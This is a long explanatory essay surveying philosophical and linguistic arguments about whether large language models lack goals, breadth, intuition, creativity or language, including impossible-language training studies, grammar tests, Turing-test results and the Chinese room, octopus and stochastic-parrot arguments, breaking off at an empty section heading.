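# Arguments that AI systems lack goals, breadth, intuition, creativity or language, and how well they hold up

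## The five claims and the form they share

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write, translate, program computers and prove theorems. People have long argued that such machines still lack something minds have, and five versions of the argument recur: that AI systems have no goals, no general breadth of ability, no intuition, no creativity and no real language. Today the dispute is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights. None of the five claims is about consciousness, although some of the arguments for them appeal to it.

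Arguments that AI systems lack goals are strongest when they admit that a chatbot's output often looks purposeful. On this view, the purpose belongs to the engineers who trained the system or to the person typing the request, and the system itself has no goals. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses the philosopher Gubelmann, who argues that chatbots cannot form intentions because they have no interests of their own.

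The case against breadth is that a system can do well on a thousand familiar tasks and still lack what it needs to handle an unfamiliar one. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, wrote in 2024 that AI tools have no "world model", meaning a common-sense grasp of how the world works, which people use whenever they meet a really new problem.

The dispute over intuition is the oldest of the five. The argument is that human judgement goes beyond any rules that anyone could write down, and a computer has only rules. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed a version of it, in which no rule book tells a driver what to do in every case, such as when a fault lights the red and green signals together. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the idea central to his critique of AI, which began in the 1960s.

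On creativity, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport says, "A system like ChatGPT doesn't create, it imitates." Such a system applies the same rules to produce every word, and it got those rules from patterns in what people had already written. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but never its meaning. They wrote that people acquire a language through joint attention, which involves noticing what someone else is attending to and guessing what that person means to convey.

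Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote Vallor, Newport, and Bender and Koller to answer them. The two philosophers hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which is about as far from the deniers' position as anyone goes.

Each of the five claims comes in a total form (the capacity is wholly absent) and a weaker one (the capacity is patchy, or works differently from ours). Writers slide between the two. Vallor, for example, denies AI a world model but says in the same passage that the human brain does "much, much better than AI" at coping with everyday problems. That comparison could be true even if both have the ability. The difference matters because a single well-documented case of the capacity refutes the total claim but is compatible with the weaker one. Mistakes are also poor evidence for the total claim. Cappelen and Dever point out that small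 children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

### From base model to agent

Some of the disagreement arises because "AI" covers several different things. A language model starts as a network with arbitrary weights. Developers feed it text, and the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across a vast body of text. The result is a base model. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* describes the prevailing view that the model keeps the weights but has no access to the text, so it cannot check whether a given book was in its training data. Some researchers now question this view.

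A program runs the model by repeatedly picking one of the probable next tokens, adding it to the text and feeding the longer text back in. A base model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well produce five more, because questions often came in lists in its training data.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The assistant still only outputs tokens. A second piece of software, the harness, makes it an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the model's input, processes its output, calls outside tools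 and keeps track of the state of the task. If the task is to repair a faulty program, for example, the harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the error messages to the model's input, and the model then outputs a correction. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing continues without a person steering each step.

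A claim can be true at one of these stages and false at another. Newport also wrote that ChatGPT has "no memory of past conversations". That is true of a bare model, which carries nothing from one run to the next except its weights, but false of an agent whose harness saves notes and puts them back into the model's input. A denier may fairly answer that this memory is in the harness and not in the model, but must then say which of the two the claim is about. Claims about goals also depend on the stage. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that a base model has no goals of its own, that an assistant shows the goal-shaped behaviour its training and prompts impose, and that an agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals autonomously. Two researchers, one studying base models and the other agents, could therefore report opposite findings about "AI" and both be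 right.

### Turing's list

Turing collected denials of this kind in 1950 under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". Critics of his day granted that a machine might do many things but insisted it would never do X. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* counts sixteen abilities proposed for X. Four of them match claims still made today: having initiative, showing as much diversity of behaviour as a person, using words properly, and doing something really new (which is related to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine only does what people order it to do). The other twelve are learning from experience, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, having a sense of humour, thinking about itself, being kind, being resourceful, being beautiful, being friendly, falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

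Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he thought they had reached them by ordinary induction. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and they concluded that machines had to be like that. Turing compared them to English children who generalize from a bad sample and decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He argued that many of the limits came from the tiny storage of the machines of the time; until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits was very rare. He also made an observation that still applies today. When someone described how a machine might manage one of these feats, critics were unimpressed, because any method a machine could use seemed to them "really rather base".

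The diagnosis explains why people found the denials obvious, but it does not refute them, since a belief with a poor origin can still be true. It also fits today's more careful deniers badly, because they support their claims by naming something specific that the capacity requires and the machine lacks.

### Two premises and three replies

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Having capacity F requires L.
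2. The system lacks L.
3. So the system lacks F.

For Vallor, F is coping with novel problems and L is a world model, while for Bender and Koller, F is language and L includes joint attention. Newport's remark about imitation doesn't yet fit the form, because it goes straight from describing the mechanism to the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it is still a great painting. To turn the remark into a lack argument, Newport would have to say what creating requires that producing words by fixed rules cannot supply.

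The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cappelen and Dever call the exchange the Game of Lacks and name a reply to each premise.

The "Not Needed" reply denies that F requires L. It needs a reason, and the best one is a known example of something that has F without L. Some philosophers, for instance, tie desire to pleasure and infer that a system incapable of pleasure wants nothing. Cappelen and Dever answer with a runner who wants to finish another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having finished it. Humans are the richest source of such examples because they vary so much and nobody doubts that they think and talk.

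The "Needed, But Present" reply is that L is required but the machine has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. For example, if thinking requires perceiving the world, text arriving through a keyboard may count as a strange sort of perception. The risk is that a notion of perception loose enough to cover keyboard input may no longer be the one that made premise 1 plausible.

Cappelen and Dever treat their third move as a variety of "Needed, But Present", but it works differently, by inference from F to L rather than by a search for L. Suppose there is a case that Smith murdered Jones, and a sceptic objects that the murderer must own a gun and Smith does not. One can reply that, since Smith did it, Smith must own a gun. The premise that the murderer must own a gun supports either inference, and which to draw depends on how strong the evidence is that Smith did it and that Smith has no gun. If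 Smith signed a confession, and the only evidence against Smith owning a gun is that fewer than half the people in the area own one, Smith probably has a gun. If the only evidence of guilt is that Smith owed Jones money, and a careful search has turned up no gun, we should doubt that Smith is the murderer.

The confession works as evidence because nobody needs a view about guns to accept it. The argument from F to L begs the question when the evidence for F persuades only those who already grant L. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this danger with the Loch Ness monster. A sighting might be good evidence, but it won't persuade a sceptic, who doubts both the sightings and the monster. Yet their own main evidence is that people who talk to Claude can simply observe it understanding their questions. They defend this by saying that nearly everyone without a theory to protect reacts this way, and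 that no starting point satisfies every sceptic. That seems too quick, because the sceptic agrees that Claude's reply was relevant and informative and disputes only whether understanding produced it. The argument from F to L is stronger where F shows up in results that both sides can check. The validity of a new proof doesn't depend on anyone's view of world models, so if finding the proof required a world model, the system had one.

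### A worked example: can a chatbot assert anything?

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that language models cannot do this. They say assertion requires outputs with a descriptive function, meaning outputs that are supposed to be correct. It also requires a speaker whom others can sanction for breaking the norms of assertion, since it is a social practice. Base models don't meet the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that they still don't meet the second.

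According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings shape its behaviour in training, so Butlin and Viebahn see no decisive obstacle in the first two conditions. But they think nothing is good or bad for a language model. They defend the need for the third condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to its record, but it would be odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that the button punishes it. It lacks interests, and to have them a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something.

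A "Not Needed" reply has to find an asserter whom nobody can sanction. The writer of an untraceable note doesn't qualify, because they are still the kind of being that others could sanction. Small children are a better case. A toddler who is asked about the day may answer "zoo!", and Williams and Bayne see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a toddler. If the toddler has asserted something, premise 1 is false. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a different version of the reply, which accepts that the machine's output is only "quasi-assertion" and questions what difference that makes to the listener. An airport announcement, for example, passes on the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it. Shifting the question from what assertion is to whether it matters may be an improvement, but it does not refute Butlin and Viebahn's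 conclusion.

In support of "Needed, But Present", Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has the goal of answering questions helpfully, that people can thwart this goal (by deleting the system, say, or training it on misinformation), and that a being whose goals fail is worse off. One could add that losing credibility would also thwart the goal, because an assistant nobody believes cannot help anybody. The argument then depends on whether the goal is real and the system's own. The thermometer also has a job it can fail at, so unless a goal is different from a job, it has interests too. Cunningham and Bileschi (2025) take a more practical approach, proposing that societies could set up an AI "individual" as a target for sanctions, for example to make contracts with AI workable, without settling whether it is conscious. This might well work as governance, but it would not satisfy Butlin and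 Viebahn, who think the sanction has to be bad for the system itself.

Arguing from F to L here would mean claiming that chatbots plainly assert, so others must be able to sanction them. That begs the question, because Butlin and Viebahn know how fluent the output is and dispute whether it amounts to assertion.

Williams and Bayne argue that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler learning to assert has some of the required abilities and has only partly acquired others, and they class chatbots the same way, as "proto-asserters". Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can defend, explain and withdraw a statement. Other philosophers reply that speech acts do not come in degrees; for example, a person has either promised or not. The graded view looks more plausible for a capacity that every human acquires bit by bit. If it is right, Butlin and Viebahn have described a limit on chatbot assertion, not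 its absence. Even their full conclusion would not imply that chatbots lack language. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' sentences have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that chatbots perform speech acts.

### Evidence from behaviour and from inside

Behaviour is the natural evidence about F. The way to test whether a system can solve a kind of problem is to give it many such problems, including ones unlike any in its training data. But behaviour alone cannot settle how the system solved them. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reacting to its trainer's unintended movements. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that converses just as a person would but has no intelligence. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises a more everyday form of the worry,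 that a model may reproduce people's behaviour in a psychology experiment without the mental process the experiment was designed to test.

Evidence from inside the model bears mostly on L. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it, so researchers also alter the activity and see how the model's behavior changes. Williams and Bayne describe a 2024 experiment in which Marks and Tegmark studied two LLaMA models and found directions in their internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The models therefore carried information about truth that affected their behavior. This is hard to reconcile with the idea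 that a language model has no internal trace of the difference between true and false, though it doesn't show that the model believes anything.

Cappelen and Dever are wary of such findings, even though they often favour their side. Researchers may label a component a dog-snout detector because the image that excites it most looks like a snout to them, but more is needed for it to represent snouts for the model. A failed search also proves little, since the relevant process may be somewhere nobody has looked. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are more hopeful in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They think evidence from inside models makes the "mere imitation" picture increasingly untenable, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

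Experiments of either kind can show that a system has F, or that L is present after all, but they cannot show whether F requires L. No probe can establish that assertion needs sanctions, for example, or that language needs joint attention. The most persistent disagreements are about premises like these.

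## Language: grammar and conversation

The best-known denial that language models have language comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) note that young children pick up a grammar quickly and from very little speech. They attribute this to a universal grammar, an inborn set of constraints on which languages humans can learn. They argue that ChatGPT and similar programs lack these constraints and therefore "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

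Critics have concluded from this that language models can teach us nothing about human language and that the models are, in the words of the essay's last sentence, linguistically incompetent. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because somebody who could learn Martian as easily as English would still speak English. To show that the models lack language, critics would need the premise that having a language requires inborn limits on which languages one can learn, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept that. The first conclusion is more serious, and it rests on a claim that researchers can test.

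### What makes a language impossible

An impossible language is one that no child could acquire as a first language in the ordinary way, however much of it they heard. Linguists disagree about where the boundary lies, but languages with rules that count words are a standard example. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, illustrates such a rule with English questions. Moving the third word of "The dog will bark" to the front gives the correct question, "Will the dog bark?" But the same rule turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" English speakers instead move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and to find it they have to group the words into phrases.

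Changing one rule of English is therefore enough to make an impossible language. English could, for example, keep its vocabulary and statements but form every question by moving the third word to the front. "The old dog will bark" would then become "Dog the old will bark?" This rule is simpler to state than the English one, and a beginner could program it in minutes, yet linguists know of no human language that works this way.

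People can still learn such rules as a puzzle. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Defenders of universal grammar reply that brain imaging shows people using different brain regions for the impossible rules. A rule can therefore be "impossible", in the sense of being outside the ordinary human capacity for language, and still be learnable. This complicates the comparison with language models, which have no obvious counterpart to the difference between acquiring a language and solving a puzzle.

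### Training models on impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran the experiment that most later work follows up on. They took BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears, and rewrote every sentence by a fixed procedure to produce a series of artificial languages. In some, they shuffled the words, either at random or in an order that depended on the sentence's length. In others, they reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural. One of these languages turns "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" into "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", with the marker S always four words after the verb. The control language put the marker directly after the verb.

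The researchers then trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model design, from scratch on each language, five times with different starting weights. They measured learning by perplexity on 10,000 sentences the models had not seen. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely ones. If perplexity falls faster and further for one language than for another, the first is easier to learn.

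English was the easiest for the models to learn. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by shuffles that depended on length, then shuffles within small groups of neighbouring words. Reversed English was only slightly harder than its control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs. When Kallini and colleagues tested the marker alone in the counting languages, they found that the models had learned to count to four but predicted the marker better when it stood next to the verb.

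Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the difficult languages were difficult for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no structure to learn. A language with a different word order for every sentence length is really many languages, which anybody would expect to be harder to learn than one. Most of the others were nearly as easy as English, as Chomsky predicted. Hunter points out a flaw in the counting test. It compares a marker four words from the verb with a marker right beside it, so the counting rule may have been harder only because of the distance. A fairer control would also move the marker away from the verb, but to a place that depends on phrases, such as the end of the verb's object. The test would then compare "He clean it S with a big red broom", which follows the phrase rule, with "He clean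 it with a big S red broom", which follows the counting rule.

Both objections seem right. They undermine the suggestion that small models share the human aversion to counting, but not the weaker finding that these models learn some things better than others.

Evidence from other languages is more mixed. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 models on the same sentences in 12 languages. Each real language was easier for the models to learn than every impossible version of itself, except that Italian with each pair of words swapped was marginally easier than Italian. But some impossible versions of one language were easier than other real languages. For example, English with its words shuffled in threes was easier than Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

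Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference. They compared nine languages with six altered versions of each, and the real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. When they reversed whole sentences, the real version was easier for only two of the nine languages. They divided text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used some different training settings, which they acknowledge could explain the disagreement. They also argue, reasonably, that if such details can flip the result, learning curves are a poor explanation of why human languages look the way they do.

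These were all small models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger ones in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The four-word counting rule raised perplexity by 33% in GPT-2 but by only 1.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. The gap did not close for random shuffles. However, the larger models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered English. They only had to learn how it differed from a language they knew, much as an English speaker learns Pig Latin. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because a Qwen model with half a billion weights showed a gap of 2.2%, while a Llama model six times as large showed one of 13.2%.

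Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is therefore false if taken literally, but he is right that language models have no built-in limit confining them to human languages. They learn several languages no child would acquire, some of them about as well as English, so their success can't by itself explain why human languages share the patterns they do. Futrell and Mahowald accept much of this. They hold that models have soft biases, such as learning relationships between nearby words more easily than between distant ones, and that linguists can learn from these biases without assuming that models share every human one. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, likewise want to use both the similarities and the differences between models and humans as evidence about what makes a language learnable. The idea that linguists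 can learn nothing about language from models looks too strong, though how much they can learn is still an open question.

### Judging grammar: ask, or measure?

Whether a model has learned the grammar of English is a separate question. Researchers often test it with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single respect, one grammatical and the other not. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, so the log probability of a whole sentence is a sum:

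log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total log probability. For example, "John was craving a glass of cold water" and "John was craving a glass of water cold" share their first six words, so only the last two affect the comparison. With invented numbers, the model might give "cold" a probability of 1/64 after "a glass of", and "water" 1/4 after "cold". In base-2 logarithms these are −6 and −2, which add up to −8. In the other order, "water" might get 1/4 and "cold" after it 1/1,024, or −2 and −10, for a total of −12. The grammatical sentence is higher by 4, which makes it 2⁴ = 16 times as probable. Comparing only the first differing word would have favored the ungrammatical sentence, which is why the test adds up the whole sentence.

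Researchers can also test a model's grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues did this and concluded that models do much worse than people. Hu and colleagues responded in 2024 by comparing the probabilities that models assign to the sentences in minimal pairs, which are nearly identical except that one is grammatical and the other isn't. They found that the models gave higher probability to the sentences people judge grammatical.

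The verdict depends on the method because answering a question about whether a sentence is grammatical requires a model to apply the concept of grammaticality and report a judgement, which many competent speakers do badly. Children follow the English question rule for years before they can say anything about it, if they ever can. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, cite a test question they weren't sure how to answer themselves. In it, "glart" names a kind of alien and also means to please, and the model must say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and explained an assumption it depended on. Comparing probabilities doesn't require the model to report a judgement, but it is an easier test because the model only has to rank two sentences, and guessing would get half the pairs right.

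Another difficulty is that grammar is only one of the things that affect a sentence's probability. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, gave eight models sets of sentences in which John craves a glass of cold water, cold beer, water cold, cold tears or cold laptops. If low probability were a sign of bad grammar, the ungrammatical "water cold" type should have been the least probable. However, odd but grammatical sentences of the "cold tears" type were about as improbable, and those of the "cold laptops" type were even less probable.

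This shows that a low score doesn't establish that a sentence is ungrammatical. It is weaker evidence that models don't know grammar, since laptops in a glass are improbable for reasons unrelated to syntax, and a good minimal pair holds those reasons constant. Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that scoring the grammatical sentence higher in such pairs doesn't prove that a model treats "ungrammatical" as a separate category. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out. Futrell and Mahowald cite probes, and experiments that alter a model's internal activity, as evidence that models represent sentences as phrases within phrases. They add that these representations are sometimes wrong and don't always generalize as a person's would.

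### Do models only model language?

Chomsky's followers could accept all this and still object that a language model captures only the text people produce, not the mental system that produces it. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, replies that the text is all there is to model. He borrows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything said and written. On this view, grammar is a summary of the most frequent patterns, and an exception is a rarer pattern. Borchmann's position implies that a system that has mastered the patterns has mastered the language, because there is no "deep structure" beyond them to learn.

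This is a "Not Needed" reply, and it succeeds rather easily because its conclusion follows mostly from the definition. It also has trouble explaining a sentence Chomsky made famous in 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers recognized it as grammatical even though its word combinations were extremely rare, so their knowledge went beyond a record of what people had said. Borchmann could answer that they reasoned by analogy with familiar sentences, but an analogy that ignores the particular words and keeps their grammatical roles is already close to a grammar.

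Models may have learned grammatical structure too. Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference from "trained on strings of words" to "can only represent strings of words", which they compare to saying that people hear sounds and so can only know about sounds. Their example is question formation. Researchers in 2018 found that an earlier type of network, trained to turn statements into questions, learned a rule based on word order instead of phrases. In a 2025 study, models trained on the same data with a more realistic task learned the phrase-based rule. This answers Chomsky's followers better than redefining language does, because Futrell and Mahowald accept the followers' standard and argue that models can meet it.

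### How much text a learner needs

Children learn from far less language than models do. Yang and colleagues say a child takes in ten million words in the first two to five years of life. Jia and colleagues list 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen2.5 models, over a million times as many. A person who heard five million words a year would need roughly three million years to hear that much.

The gap is good evidence that children learn language with the help of something these models lack, whether a universal grammar, more general learning abilities or the chance to see and do things while people talk. It is weak evidence that a trained model has no language, since the model may have learned it slowly. The objection is strongest against the claim that language models explain how children learn language.

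Researchers therefore also train models on child-sized amounts of text, and BabyLM began as a challenge to do this well. Models can learn some grammar at that scale. Those that Kallini and colleagues trained on BabyLM text learned to match the singular or plural marker to the subject of the sentence. Subtler rules are harder to learn. English speakers can say "You left because Sam ate the cake", but they can't ask "What did you leave because Sam ate?" Linguists call the clause beginning with "because" an island, since a question word can't move out of it. Children respect some island rules by the age of three, without being told which questions are wrong. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed strict tests on two kinds of island, including this one.

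Models with ordinary amounts of training do much better on islands, but they tend to miss the exceptions. "Which report did you file without reading?" is good English, although a question normally can't ask about something inside a "without" clause. No one has found an easy way to close the gap between models and children. According to Bowers and Mitchell, a 2025 attempt to give models a head start resembling a universal grammar did not make them much more efficient with data. On present evidence, text alone can teach a model most of English grammar, but only from more text than a child gets.

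### Passing for a person

Grammar is only part of using a language, and conversation is the more familiar test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the imitation game that Turing proposed. A judge exchanged written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, and GPT-4o only 21%.

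If judges couldn't tell the partners apart, they would pick the machine half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people in the experiment. The model had help from a prompt that gave it a suitable persona, which Jones's team found after trying many others. Jones told Popular Science that a key challenge was getting it "to not do stuff that ChatGPT does". The team wanted it to write casually and in sentence fragments, like a person texting. Spelling mistakes were difficult because a model told to make them put one in every word.

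The result counts against the claim that machines cannot hold a conversation. The judges chose the topics and were looking for signs of a machine, and the model's replies still had to be relevant and fit the earlier conversation. But the scores don't track command of language very well. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, although it can translate, summarize and explain a poem and ELIZA can do none of these. Models also score better by hiding that they are machines, and the scores depend on what judges expect a machine to sound like. Jones himself says passing is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence, since an intelligent machine might fail for using the wrong slang. The same is true of language, because judges will recognize a model that answers in polished paragraphs as a machine, even though its English may be better than theirs.

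## Language: meaning and understanding

Critics of language models have argued that a system could write flawless English without understanding any of it, and also that its sentences may mean nothing except to the people who read them. These two conclusions are easy to confuse, but a machine that understands nothing can still produce meaningful text, as a photocopier does.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, which tells him what shapes to write in reply, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. The argument runs:

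1. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. So running the program isn't enough.

The systems reply rejects premise 3. Searle is only one part of the set-up, doing the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand anything by itself. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. Searle answered that he could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But plenty goes on inside people that they know nothing about. A memorized program that could discuss Chinese politics might understand Chinese even if the man who had memorized it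 did not.

The systems reply seems to block Searle's proof, though it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. Cappelen and Dever would rather drop the thought experiment, because they trust users' observations of real conversations far more than philosophers' reactions to a strange story. A simpler objection is that Searle never says what is in the rule book. A book that only lists replies is a poor candidate for understanding, and a better one would keep track of the people under discussion, where they are and what they want. Researchers can look for this kind of tracking inside a language model.

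### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is about learning. They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and it learns to predict what one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking, says they have only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

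Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to convey, which is usually something outside language. They argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, because text contains only the words, and the system cannot work out from words alone what they relate to.

The bear example was meant to show that the octopus doesn't understand language, but it is much less convincing now. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2 and got nonsense, whereas today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. One could reply that chatbots have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that text can supply much of what the octopus was missing.

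Reference is harder to get from text. Bender and Koller point out that the octopus could not pick out a coconut if someone put several objects in front of it. Cappelen and Dever think this is a hopeless test of whether a speaker can refer, because they can write about the Tianzi mountains in China without ever having been there. The usual explanation is that a word's reference depends on its history of use in a community, and a speaker who picks up the word picks up its reference too. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. The belief is still about Einstein, even though it is false.

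The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that language models inherit the reference of names in the same way, from the people who wrote their training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that a model never treats that text as sentences about anybody. It uses the text only as data about word sequences, much as a researcher might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what they say. This may describe the training method correctly, but it doesn't settle what the model ends up with, and the essay allows that a model trained this way has implicitly acquired a semantics and a conception of the world. Koch's view is a good answer to the octopus argument about reference. But it also suggests that the octopus might have been referring to coconuts all along while knowing very little about them, so it doesn't show that a model understands much.

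Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published the year after the octopus paper. They used it for a language model that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They thought readers supplied the meaning, because people tend to find it even "where there is none". The paper is mainly about the problems and dangers of ever larger models, including energy use, biased training data and the harm done when people take synthetic text at face value.

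Margaret Mitchell, who had signed that paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", restated the idea in a 2026 blog post. She wrote that AI systems do not count as stochastic parrots, and defended the phrase as a way to resist "anthropomorphic traps", in which people humanize AI. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that people fall into such traps but disputes that the phrase was originally meant as a warning about them. The 2021 paper does contain the warning, but bases it on the claim that the models have no access to meaning. Mitchell's version emphasizes the warning more, and the warning doesn't depend on that claim, since people can humanize a machine too much even if it understands a good deal. If only the language model inside a product is a parrot, the phrase no longer describes the agents that many people now use. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats the parrot argument as a cluster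 of separate claims, some refuted, some still open and some unfalsifiable. That seems right, and it helps explain why people who use the phrase so often disagree about what would change their minds.

### Does meaning need a speaker?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument that doesn't depend on whether a model has had contact with bears or coconuts:

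1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.
3. So their output has no meaning.

The case for premise 1 starts from ambiguity. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would call her statement false, although her listeners, who can see what the object is, could easily give it a true reading. So her intention must have fixed which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages and something about the speaker has to select one. Following Kripke, they add that even borrowing a name requires an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a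 pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

They require only that the right internal state cause the words, not that the speaker consciously plan them, since that would rule out most ordinary talk. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and the animal concept led her to say "bat". They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about.

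That is true only at the point where the text enters the network. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the starting vector for "bat" may carry features of both sports and animals. Attention layers then add information from the rest of the text, and if "baseball" came earlier, the animal features may drop out. A model can therefore have an internal state that separates the two kinds of bat and affects what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this state is about tokens, not bats. But that reply no longer relies on the ambiguity of "bat", and it returns to Bender and Koller's question about how text could connect a model to the world.

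Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain how people learn so much from text they consider meaningless. They compare the text to an ant's trail that happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. The ant has said nothing, but a passer-by can read the trail as though an English speaker had written it. In their view, people read a chatbot's answers the same way. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer that mentions a bat, takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant. The comparison doesn't explain why this works so well with chatbots, when people would learn no zoology by relying on ant trails.

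But reliability doesn't prove meaning. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), imagine a frog that has evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains. People could use the croak to predict rain, but it would not be an English word.

### A new name for Robespierre

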